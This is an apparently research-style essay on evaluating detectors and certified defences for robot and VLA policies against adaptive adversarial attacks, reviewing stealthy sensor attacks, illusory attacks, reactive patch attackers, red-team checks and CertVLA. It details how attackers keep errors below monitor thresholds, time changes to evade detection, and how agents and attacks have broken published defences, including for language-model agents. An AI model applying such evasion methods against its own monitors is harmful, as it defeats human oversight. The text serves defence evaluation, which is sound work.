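An attacker who knows the test and can set a sensor's reading exactly can avoid raising an alarm. They can beat a per-step limit by adding an error just below it at every step. They can beat CUSUM by raising its running sum to just below the threshold once, then adding an error of only δ per step. With the numbers above, shifting the gripper by 20 mm takes five steps under the 4 mm limit and 30 steps under CUSUM with τ = 5. CUSUM therefore gives other safeguards an extra 1.25 seconds to act, although it doesn't stop the attack.

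The detection rate against such an attacker is zero at every threshold, so a curve of detections against false alarms is useless. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed plotting two other quantities for each threshold:

- **Harm:** the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause.
- **False alarms:** the mean time between them, estimated as the length of a period without attacks divided by the number of alarms in it.

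The attacker builds a new attack for every threshold. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

In their experiments at a small water treatment plant, a CUSUM detector with a simple linear model of the water's acidity caught every attack they first tried. They then designed attacks to stay below the detection threshold. Against a linear model, such an attack could push the pH below 5, a level that damages the plant's filters, in less than three minutes. Against the most detailed nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. Both the accuracy of the model's predictions and the choice of test therefore limit the attacker.

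In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose too slowly. A per-step test prevented the overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

In simulations of a power grid, one type of controller eventually cancelled out the attack, so the final deviation was zero, but the temporary deviation could be large enough to damage equipment. A robot arm could similarly hit something and still finish in the right place, so testers should report both the peak and the final deviation.

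Urbina and colleagues also recommend using different data for each axis. Records from real operation give the most reliable false alarm rates, while simulation allows attacks that would wreck real pumps. Robot testers could likewise combine clean recordings from a working arm with simulated attacks.

### Stealthy attacks on drones and rovers

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) tested this kind of attack on vehicles. Two monitors predicted a vehicle's motion from its controls and sensors and raised an alarm if the prediction error over about two seconds exceeded a threshold. The attacker, who could run malicious code on the vehicle, learned an accurate model of its motion from five to seven missions, then altered the sensor readings by amounts small enough to keep the error below the threshold.

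On a real drone flying 50 m, one monitor allowed 60 degrees of accumulated heading error and the other allowed 45. The drone ended up 11 m off course under the first monitor, and 8 m off under the second alone or both together. A rover on a 36 m route ended up 9 m off course with both monitors running. In simulation, the drone deviated by 30 m over a 100 m mission and by more than 100 m over a 5 km mission.

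A tighter threshold reduced the harm. With the settings for another drone, which allowed only 5.6 degrees, the simulated deviation over 50 m was 4 m. However, a threshold this tight causes frequent false alarms unless normal flight is very predictable.

Predictions were worst when the drone changed flight phases, such as from cruising to landing. The monitor has to tolerate larger errors then, so an attacker can save its largest changes for these moments. This crashed the drone in simulation. Dash and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a separate threshold for each phase. A robot arm might have the same weakness when it makes contact with an object, because contact is hard to predict.

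Some of the larger changes triggered the drone's built-in emergency landing, which foiled the attack. But an attacker could also trigger a landing on purpose, in a place they chose. An alarm followed by an emergency landing still ends the mission, so researchers have since worked on recovery methods that let a vehicle complete its mission under attack.

### Illusory attacks

An attack that stays below one detector's threshold may not evade others. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) asked what an attacker would have to do to evade every detector that uses the same observations.

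Let *P* be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does over a clean run, and *Q* the same distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different they are:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = average of log(*P*/*Q*) over clean runs.

An ε-illusory attack reduces the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping this divergence at or below ε. A perfect illusory attack changes observations while keeping the divergence at zero.

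One of their examples has a single decision. The world starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the victim then sees A twice as often as B, which makes the attack detectable over repeated runs. A perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The victim still sees A a third of the time, and its expected reward falls to 1/6.

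The divergence limits every possible detector. If a detector has a false alarm rate *a* and a detection rate *p*, then

*a* log(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ KL(*P* ‖ *Q*).

When the divergence is zero, *p* must equal *a*, so the detector flags attacked runs exactly as often as clean ones, no matter how many runs it judges together. With a divergence of 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and a false alarm rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than about 21% of attacked runs. Repeated attacks provide more evidence. Ten independent runs have a total divergence of 1, which raises the limit to 71% at the same false alarm rate for a detector that judges them together.

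Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained an anomaly detector on clean runs and added a CUSUM rule, tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of clean runs. The table gives the victim's average reward, followed by the share of runs the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | Standard learned attack | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
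|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The illusory attacks did great damage on most tasks, and the detector flagged them about as rarely as clean runs, or less often. But avoiding detection weakened the attacks, most clearly on Hopper, where the perfect attack reduced the victim's reward by less than a third.

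The 0% on HalfCheetah suggests that the ε-illusory attack was still detectable in principle. If attacked runs looked exactly like clean ones, the detector would have flagged about 3% of them. The attack's training penalised observations that differed from what the simulator's physics predicted, so the attacked runs may have looked too regular. A detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might have caught them.

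Ten people also watched short clips and judged whether each showed the same system as a clean introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under the standard attack as different, compared with 32% under the ε-illusory attack and 34% with no attack. This is weak evidence that people can't detect ε-illusory attacks, because the group was small, the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and the participants misjudged about a third of the clean clips.

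The perfect attacks also required far more control than a patch gives. The attacker replaced every observation with one from a simulated run that began in a mirror image of the real starting state. A patch covering 5% of a camera image probably can't do this for a whole rollout. The theory still rules out any claim that a detector can catch all attacks on the observations it uses.

### Adding a sensor the attacker can't reach

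The limit applies only to the data that the detector receives, and adding another source of data can never reduce the divergence. If the detector also has a sensor that the attacker can't influence, the attacker has to match the joint distribution of both sources, so the false observations must agree with the trusted readings at every moment. In the mirrored CartPole attack, the victim sees the pole leaning left when it is leaning right, and a trusted angle sensor would expose this immediately.

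Wang, Xu and Li's detector uses the arm's joint readings in this way, but these don't show where other objects are. A trusted force sensor, or a camera elsewhere in the room that the attacker can't reach, might provide some of that information.

More sensors don't help if the attacker can manipulate all of them. Wu and colleagues, for instance, put their patch in view of both the wrist camera and the external camera. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make the readings match the predictions perfectly while driving the system into any state. The threat model should therefore explain why the attacker can't reach a trusted sensor.

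### Attackers who react to the robot

An attacker who watches the robot can correct their own errors. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, prepared a small set of image patches, each biasing a policy's movement in one direction. A human operator then watched the robot and chose which patch to show, if any, each time the policy planned its next actions. On each of four tasks, including one with a physical robot, operators steered the robot to a target of their choice in 40 of 40 trials. A fixed patch, optimised to make the policy behave as it would with a different target, never succeeded.

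This comparison exaggerates the benefit of reacting, because the fixed patch was made to imitate a poor example. The policy itself failed all 40 trials when the experimenters moved its target. In a more informative second experiment, Yin and colleagues used the same patches in both conditions. The operator either kept one patch in place throughout or switched between them. Over 150 steps, the robot strayed much less from the intended line when the operator switched patches, in all four directions.

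They didn't test a detector, and they inserted the patches digitally, with full access to the policy. An attacker who also had to evade a detector would have less freedom. But an attacker who can estimate the detector's running sum could pause the attack whenever the sum nears the threshold.

### What the evaluation has to add

A human operator is too slow and inconsistent for thousands of test rollouts, so the red side needs an automated attacker that reacts. Computing gradients through the whole rollout is usually impractical. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes an attack on a defence that moves its camera to collect several views. The attack worked on the complete system over four steps, but its designers could not extend it to 16 steps. A LIBERO rollout takes hundreds of steps.

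Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the outcomes of runs. The attacker is itself a policy that receives the current scene, the detector's running sum and the time left, and chooses whether to show a patch and which one. Its reward is the harm it causes, or zero if the detector raises an alarm in time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an attacker can collect data by disturbing the victim crudely, then use it to tune its strategy.

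Training can also set the penalty for detectability automatically. Franzmeyer and colleagues update its weight λ as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*D* − ε)),

where *D* is the estimated divergence and η is a step size. The weight rises while the attack is too easy to detect and falls once it is within the limit.

*Baiting AI* tested learned attackers on a real industrial control system, where their small, well-timed disturbances wore out equipment and lowered product quality. Attackers with no knowledge of the detectors cut the detection rate by 17% to 28%. The reduction was 29% to 69% with partial knowledge and reached 99.95% with full knowledge. According to the paper, fast motion control is likely to be a harder target because even millisecond delays may be noticeable there.

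Such training is slow for large policies. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained each attacker for four million steps, which took 10 to 20 hours on an older graphics card. OpenVLA takes 265 milliseconds per decision, so four million decisions one after another would take 12 days. The red side can save time by optimising a few patches first and training the attacker only to choose between them.

The tests should also include patches that appear only some of the time, as Horiba and colleagues did with three or ten appearances per rollout. To compare schedules, testers can give the attacker a fixed total exposure, such as 40 steps, and let it choose when to use them. They then run the same patch at random times to measure the value of good timing, and a random patch at the chosen times to measure the effect of covering the image at those moments.

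Finally, the harm score has to include damage that doesn't make the task fail. Dash and colleagues delayed sensor readings so that drones took about 30% longer to finish and rovers over 50% longer. A score based on task success alone would count this as no harm. Success rates also don't record contact with the scene. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on LIBERO-Long, the arm was in contact for 8.9 steps on average after an attack, compared with 3.9 after a random patch and 0.5 after a clean run.

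Testers can instead add up the harm *h*ₜ at each step until the defence acts or the rollout ends:

*H* = Σ *h*ₜ.

Depending on the claim, *h*ₜ could be the distance from the path of the matched clean run, the contact force above a safe limit, or the time lost. A second clean run shows how much *H* arises by chance. For each threshold, the testers can then plot the largest average *H* that any attack achieved against the mean operating time between false alarms, as Urbina and colleagues did for industrial plants.

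Some harm, such as wear on a gripper, also accumulates from one rollout to the next. If a detector resets its sum at the start of every task, an attacker can do a little damage in each one without ever reaching the threshold. To test for this, the red side needs to attack a long series of tasks in which neither the detector nor the damage resets.

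## When a failed attack is evidence of a strong defence

If the red side adapts its patches to a detector, times them over whole rollouts and still can't get past it, either the detector is strong or the red side attacked badly. One successful attack within the threat model disproves a claim of robustness, but a failed attack supports the claim only if the same attack would have beaten a weaker defence.

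*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a robustness claim to a theorem, because it covers every attack the threat model allows. Readers should assume that a defence is not robust until its designers give good evidence. A flaw in the designers' tests is enough to reject that evidence, even if nobody has broken the defence.

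### The record of published defences

The history of image classifiers supports this starting assumption. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they tested. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Their attacks that year still beat all thirteen defences they re-tested. They reported every defence they had initially selected, so the result does not come from omitting defences that held.

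*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve language-model defences and reached attack success above 90% for most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. But *AutoDojo* (2026) ran adaptive attacks on ten defences for language-model agents and found that some gave real protection, especially those that work at the system level instead of through prompts or filters.

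### Checks on the attack

A failed attack is better evidence of a strong defence if the attack passes some basic checks, most of which come from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. Each check compares two results when the testers already know which should be higher, so the reverse order points to a fault in the attack.

The attack should beat the undefended policy. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tests a defence that protects language-model agents from poisoned tool descriptions. Attacks reworded to evade the defence never succeeded against it, but the rewording also made them less successful when there was no defence, so their failure is weak evidence that the defence is strong. Two optimisation-based attacks were stronger than the originals and still rarely succeeded against the defence, which is better evidence. On a robot, the red side can run this check with the patch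 it optimised at a penalty weight of zero. That patch should do about as much harm as the best static attack.

The attack's success rate should also rise as the attacker is allowed to change more of the input, and approach 100% when there is no limit. If an attacker can change every pixel by half its range, any image can become solid grey, so a classifier that still does better than guessing has not been tested against a working attack. Robot testers can enlarge the patch until it replaces the whole camera image. The attacker could then show the policy a recording of a different task, which would look normal to a detector that uses only images. If undetected harm stays low even then, the attack's optimiser is failing. If the detector also uses joint readings, the attacker must be able to change those too for the test to be unlimited.

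More optimisation steps should never make an attack's result worse. If an attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step, the step size is often too large. For a robot policy, this check applies to the loss on the frames used for optimisation. The robot's failure rate from new starting states can fall with more steps for other reasons, such as chance or a patch that overfits those frames.

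An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker with partial access can, so full access should never give a worse result. If a patch made without gradients, or copied from another policy, causes more undetected harm than one made with gradients, the gradients are probably misleading. Testers should compare the attacks on each starting state, because similar averages can hide cases where only the weaker attacker succeeded. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, flags results in which a gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based ones.

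For the same reason, an informed attack should cause at least as much undetected harm as a static one, since the attacker can always reuse the static patch. The paper on ME-Net, the defence that deletes and reconstructs pixels, reports two adaptive attacks that both did worse than a standard attack. The paper on the defence that blends images reports an adaptive attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 57%, compared with 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues still treated this small gap as a warning, because an adaptive attack should almost always do much better.

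Gradient search should beat random search, so if a random change succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improvement. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. That many rollouts from each starting state would take too long on a robot, but testers can score random patches on recorded frames and run only the most promising ones.

If the defence makes random choices, the attack should succeed once testers fix those choices. An attack that still fails has some other problem.

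Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it meets every item on their checklist. A useless defence can meet them all, and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not.

### A detector that the attack should beat

The most direct check is to run the attack on a defence that has a known weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues do this for image classifiers. They keep the classifier's internal features but train a new final layer with two classes. One class contains the original image and slightly altered copies, and the other contains copies altered as much as the rules allow. Once the new layer separates the two classes perfectly, at least one permitted change must flip the label. They then run the attack that the defence's designers used on this classifier. If the attack can't find such a change, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence that the defence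 is strong.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of this test. In the regular version, the attack has to find an example that raises no alarm, like the planted ones. In the inverted version, it has to find an example that raises an alarm. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and required a success rate of at least 95%. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of them. Nobody had previously broken two of the eleven:

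- One attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases. The designers' code had left some of the classifier's layers in training mode, which changed its behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly. The real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.
- The other attack ignored the detector it was meant to test. It scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack, which also imitated the features of a normal image, scored 99% and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

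The test can also miss problems. Two flawed evaluations passed it, one because the designers had run a working attack with the wrong labels, and the other because the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search succeeded in over 75% of cases. Testers should therefore also run random search on the weakened defence and check that the real attack does much better.

A robot version could raise the detector's alarm threshold. Suppose the real threshold is 0.5, and another team has already made a harmful patch that scores 0.7. The testers raise the threshold to 0.75 and ask the red side to start from a random pattern. The other team's patch would raise no alarm at this threshold, so a successful attack certainly exists. If the red side can't find one, its failure at 0.5 is not evidence that the detector is strong.

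### Warning signs during optimisation

The optimisation itself can also show why an attack failed. Pintor and colleagues define six warning signs that software can check automatically.

| Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use a smooth substitute for the step that blocks it |
| The loss changes by 10% or more on average under tiny changes to the input | Average over random draws |
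| The attack succeeds partway through but returns a later, failed attempt | Return the best attempt |
| The loss is still falling at the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack beats a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even without limits | Change the loss |

The third sign is a programming error, found in four widely used attack libraries. The fourth sign is that the lowest loss reached so far, recorded at every step, is still falling when the attack stops. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total fall, the attack has not finished.

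They tried the signs on seven defences that earlier work had already shown were badly tested. Every original evaluation triggered at least one sign, while two sound evaluations included for comparison triggered none. After they applied the remedies, the defences' accuracy under attack fell from 32–95% to 9% or less. Two of the seven were detectors, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 1% and from 75% to 3%.

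Pintor and colleagues also examined six more recent defences with a standard automatic attack. For all six, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, which triggered the last sign. This makes the measured robustness of those defences less reliable, but it doesn't show that they are weak. Even an attack that triggers no signs may be worse than one that nobody has tried.

### When to stop and who should attack

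The red side can't try every attack, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues faced this problem with the defence with a separate detector for each class, which kept 11% accuracy under their attack. They gave several reasons for thinking the true figure was not much lower. Both the defence and the attack were simple, which left less room for error, and doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

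A robot evaluation could set a similar rule in advance. The red side would stop once its attack passes the checks, doubling the steps and restarts raises undetected harm by less than an agreed margin, and a different kind of attack does no better. The number of rollouts limits how small that margin can be. With 200 starting states and outcomes that differ on 10% of them, the 95% interval for a change extends about 4.4 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about 960 starting states.

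The people who built a detector are poorly placed to apply such a rule, because after months of trying to make it work they have to try equally hard to break it. An independent red team doesn't have this conflict, particularly if it gets credit for finding weaknesses. Independent re-tests were rare in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one for every ten new defence papers. Red teams can also make mistakes, so the blue side should have a chance to check their results. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they had attacked and offered them code or attack images. All but one group replied, and those who did agreed the attacks worked.

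AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 could not be automated. In the 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 37% of published defences as implemented in their research code, and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Models have improved a great deal since. An agent is therefore a cheap first red team, but if its attack fails, that attack needs the same checks as anyone else's.

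Any outside test depends on working code. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 defence papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46 of them after a few hours' work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. The blue side should therefore release the exact policy and detector it tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. Code also shows what the designers did. The paper on blending images described its adaptive attack differently in the main text and the appendix, and Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to find out which description was right.

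The red side should publish its failed attempts too, with the loss curves, settings and computing time for each. Readers can then see which ideas the red side never tried and which it abandoned early. Tramèr and colleagues described their first hypotheses and dead ends for every defence they attacked, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the attack that worked. The public web page *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* has logs of AI agents' attempts on each defence, including the failed ones.

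### Proofs for a stated class of attacks

Attacks can only lower the estimate of how robust a defence is. If a policy still succeeds in 60% of rollouts under the strongest known attack, its success rate under the worst possible attack is at most 60%. A certificate, a proof covering every attack in a stated class, sets a minimum. If a proof guaranteed 40%, the worst-case rate for that class would lie between 40% and 60%. An attack within the class that pushed success below 40% would reveal an error in the proof or the code.

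*PatchCleanser* (2021) provides such proofs for image classifiers. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can change the final label. Testers can therefore count these certified images without running any attack. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls the share of certified images the certified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound on accuracy under patch attacks.

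Another method, randomised smoothing, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The larger the majority, the larger the change to the input that provably can't alter that answer. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort a model's free-form output into classes, such as the commands of a service robot. They also show that the method can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies than usual with little loss.

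### How CertVLA checks an action

*CertVLA* adapts *PatchCleanser*'s masking method to continuous movements by accepting action chunks that are close enough. Each time the policy receives an image, the defence does the following:

1. It applies a first mask *i* and computes the action chunk *A*ᵢ.
2. It adds each of the *K* masks in turn as a second mask *j* and computes the chunk *A*ᵢⱼ.
3. It divides the difference between *A*ᵢⱼ and *A*ᵢ by *Q*ᵢⱼ, the 95th percentile of that difference on clean images.
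4. If the result is at most τ for every second mask, the robot executes *A*ᵢ and the defence certifies the step. If not, the defence tries the next first mask.
5. If no first mask passes, the robot executes the chunk with the lowest score so far, without a certificate.

Nobody has to know where the patch is, because one of the second masks must cover it. Under that mask, the policy's prediction is the same as it would be without a patch. A chunk that is close to the predictions under all the second masks is therefore close to one that the patch did not affect.

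If a step is certified, the executed chunk is provably within the tolerance of a prediction that the patch could not influence. This holds for any patch pattern, including one optimised against the defence. A rollout is certified if every step is, even if the patch moves between steps.

This guarantees that the robot completes its task only if we also assume that it succeeds whenever all its chunks stay within the tolerance. The patch must also fit inside a square of a set size in every camera view. Masks *M* pixels wide and *s* pixels apart cover patches up to *M* − *s* + 1 pixels wide, so 75-pixel masks placed 38 pixels apart cover patches up to 38 pixels. A printed patch could meet this limit at the start of a rollout and exceed it when the wrist camera moves closer.

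The defence sets τ using clean episodes, so that at most a share α of new clean episodes should fail to earn a certificate. The main experiments used an α of 0.5, so an operator who treated every missing certificate as an alarm could get false alarms in up to half of clean rollouts. A smaller α would reduce false alarms, but it would also widen the tolerance and weaken the guarantee.

### CertVLA's results and cost

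The table gives the percentage of rollouts that succeeded with the defence running, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The certified columns count only successful rollouts in which every step had a certificate.

| Policy | Patch, all | Patch, certified | Texture, all | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
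| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

*PatchCleanser* certifies clean images against all possible patches, so its certified robust accuracy is a minimum. *CertVLA* certifies rollouts only under the particular attacks in the test, and its certified rates could fall under a different patch that makes the masked predictions disagree more often. The 94% for OpenVLA-OFT therefore doesn't mean that the policy would succeed in 94% of rollouts under every patch.

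On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without the patch, four with it, and six with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. The two extra successes with the defence could easily be due to chance, given only ten trials.

Each decision can require up to 1 + *K* + *K*² runs of the policy. With *K* = 64 masks, a number used in *CertVLA*'s tests of its settings, the maximum is 4,161 runs, though 66 are enough if the first mask passes immediately. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per decision for OpenVLA. At that speed, 66 runs one after another would take over 17 seconds, and 4,161 would take about 18 minutes. Processing many masked images in parallel would shorten the wait but need much more computing power.

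## What tests of robot defences have shown

Few published studies test a defended robot policy against an informed attacker, and those that do vary widely in how hard the attacker tried. For VLA models, Wang, Xu and Li came closest to a fair contest when they tested their own detector, which compares camera features with joint readings. The detector needs much less compute than *CertVLA* because it checks an image without extra runs of the policy.

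### A detector that compares the camera with the joint sensors

The detector works on the small squares into which the policy's visual encoder divides each image. It takes four steps:

1. It calculates from the joint readings which squares should contain the wrist, palm and gripper.
2. It measures how far each square's features lie from typical robot features and from typical background features, both learned from 1,000 clean frames per suite. The distance to background minus the distance to robot is the square's robot-likeness.
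3. It turns these values into weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the most robot-like squares.
4. It computes the suspicion score *D* = √(Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ²), where *d*ₖ is the distance from square *k* to the nearest square that should contain the robot. Inside that region, *d*ₖ is zero.

If a patch eight squares from the arm draws 10% of the weight and the rest stays on the arm, the score is √(0.1 × 8²), or about 2.5. At 1% of the weight, the score drops to 0.8.

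When the score exceeds the threshold, the defence uses gradients to find the squares that contribute most to the score. It hides them from the encoder one at a time until the score is low enough or it reaches a limit. It never hides squares in the region where the arm should be.

On OpenVLA, with 280 clean and 280 attacked frames per suite, the detector's AUROC averaged at least 0.990 for each of the seven patch attacks and 0.974 for the added robot arm. Deep kNN, an older method that measures how far an image's features are from those of clean images, came close on the patches (0.942 to 0.994) but scored only 0.781 on the arm. On π0, Deep kNN did slightly better than the new detector on all three patches. The joint readings therefore help most when an attack looks natural.

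At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 97.8% of attacked frames and 1.7% of clean frames on OpenVLA, and 93.8% of attacked frames and 0.9% of clean frames on π0. Wang, Xu and Li don't report the share of clean rollouts with at least one false alarm. On OpenVLA, that share could be from 1.7% to nearly 100%, depending on how much the false alarms cluster in the same rollouts.

False alarms seem to do little damage because the defence responds by hiding only part of the image. In closed-loop tests with 100 episodes per suite, OpenVLA's average clean success was 68% both with and without the defence. Under the seven patches, average success was below 5% without the defence and between 60% and 65% with it. The paper describes the attacks in these episodes as "detected by our VPC detector", so it is unclear whether episodes with missed attacks were dropped. Dropping them would probably have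 had little effect on the results, since the detector flagged at least 91% of attacked frames on every suite.

On the physical arm, the gain from 5 to 16 successes in 20 attacked trials is too large to be explained by chance. But every trial used the same static patch (UPA) and the same task, putting a yellow duck in a blue bowl.

### Two attempts to evade it

Wang, Xu and Li then attacked their detector with full knowledge of how it works. They built two variants of UADA and tested both on OpenVLA with LIBERO-Spatial, over a range of weights λ:

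- **Feature-preserving attack.** The penalty is the average relative change in the features of the squares that contain the robot. This attack never uses the suspicion score.
- **Detection-aware attack.** The penalty is the suspicion score *D* itself.

In both cases, the patch did its usual damage when λ was small, but it disturbed the robot's features or set off the detector. As λ grew, the disturbance or the detector's score fell and so did the damage, until the patch did about as much harm as random noise.

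The feature-preserving attack is the more informative of the two. UADA lost its effect even when it only had to leave the robot's features unchanged, which suggests that it works largely by disturbing them. If only the detection-aware attack had failed, the most likely explanation might have been that the score is hard to optimise against. Because both failed, an attacker who uses UADA against OpenVLA probably faces a real trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

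It is much less clear how far this extends. The tests cover one attack family, one policy and one suite. The penalty has no hinge, which probably weakened the attack. The paper doesn't report the number of optimisation steps or restarts, and it doesn't apply the diagnostic checks that would show whether the optimiser was working.

The printed formulas also have inconsistent signs. The paper defines the UADA loss as the size of the action error, which the attacker wants to increase, and then adds a score that the attacker wants to decrease. The results suggest that the code uses the correct signs, but readers would need the code to confirm it.

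A determined red side would also try attacks that avoid the trade-off. One is a sticker on the gripper. Robot-like features there add nothing to the score, because *d*ₖ is zero, and the defence never hides that region. Wang, Xu and Li tested patches at 50 positions, and the AUROC stayed above 0.90 even close to the arm, but their closest group starts one square away from it. Another is a patch that changes how the policy represents the target object, which they acknowledge their detector may miss. Either attack might be weak, but a claim that informed attackers can't win needs tests of both.

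### Patches that the detector catches but the robot ignores

The π0 results show why detection figures should be reported alongside harm figures. For each attack, the table gives π0's success rate without the defence and the detector's average AUROC.

| Attack on π0 | Success, all suites (%) | Success, Object (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 95 | – |
| VLA-Hijack | 21.3 | 25 | 0.998 |
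| Added robot arm | 45.3 | 61 | 0.950 |
| UPA-RFAS | 76.3 | 97 | 0.986 |
| EDPA | 81.5 | 95 | 0.998 |

The detector has the same AUROC on EDPA and VLA-Hijack, although VLA-Hijack lowered the policy's success rate by about 71 points and EDPA by about 10. The detector shouldn't get credit in a security score for catching a patch that does nothing, such as either of the last two on Object.

Leaving out the two weak patches would hardly change the average AUROC, because the detector also did very well on VLA-Hijack, but the evidence for π0 would then consist of only one effective patch and the added arm, which has the lowest AUROC of the four. The weak patches may also be unusually easy to detect. Wang, Xu and Li note that patches optimised for π0 often have irregular patterns, and Deep kNN detected them almost perfectly without any joint readings. A better attack on π0 might produce a more harmful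 patch that is also harder to detect.

### Adaptive attacks that helped the robot

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) contains a clear example of an adaptive attack that went wrong. The defended policies control simulated walking and running robots. They predate VLA models and read a list of numbers, such as joint angles, instead of images. The attacker can shift each number by a small amount.

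The detector is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If any number in its output differs from the matching number in the actual observation by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and a second network, the denoiser, replaces the observation with a cleaned-up version. Xiong and colleagues tested two policies on each of five robots against four kinds of attack.

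The defence worked well against static attacks. One policy for the four-legged Ant scored a reward of 5,538 with the defence and no attack. An attack that changes the actions as much as possible reduced the undefended policy's reward to −351, and the defence restored it to 5,404. Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their reward. But Xiong and colleagues chose the alarm threshold so that the detector missed almost no attacks, which means they used attack data to set it.

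They then adapted all four attacks to the defence. The defended policies earned less reward under the adapted attacks than under the static ones in 16 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, the same in one, and more in 23. The largest fall was 28%. The largest rise was 63%, for a policy controlling the one-legged Hopper, whose reward went from 2,219 to about 3,600, slightly above its reward with the defence and no attack.

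An informed attacker can always reuse the static attack, so a rise in reward points to a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the attack was harder because of randomness in the two networks and having to fool the detector and the policy together. They don't mention averaging over the randomness.

The formulas suggest another explanation. In the main text, the attacker reduces the gap between the attacked observation and the detector's reconstruction, but in the appendix, the attacker increases the gap between the reconstruction and the clean observation. The attacked observation must stay close to the clean one, so moving the reconstruction away from the clean observation also moves it away from the attacked one. If the code follows the appendix, the attacker was therefore making an alarm more likely.

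This can't explain every rise in reward. One of the four attacks trains its own attacking policy against the defended robot and doesn't use that formula, yet the reward rose in five of its ten cases. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of those five.

The falls in reward are still useful because they show harm that an attacker can certainly cause. For Ant's other policy, adapting the attacks made all four stronger and reduced the lowest reward from 2,137 to about 1,770. The reward without an attack was 5,804.

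### An attack on one detector, scored on another

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for backdoors in game-playing policies, including those for two-player contests between simulated robots. Its detector fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, and the detector uses that uncertainty as the suspicion score. Behaviour unlike anything in the clean episodes should produce a high score.

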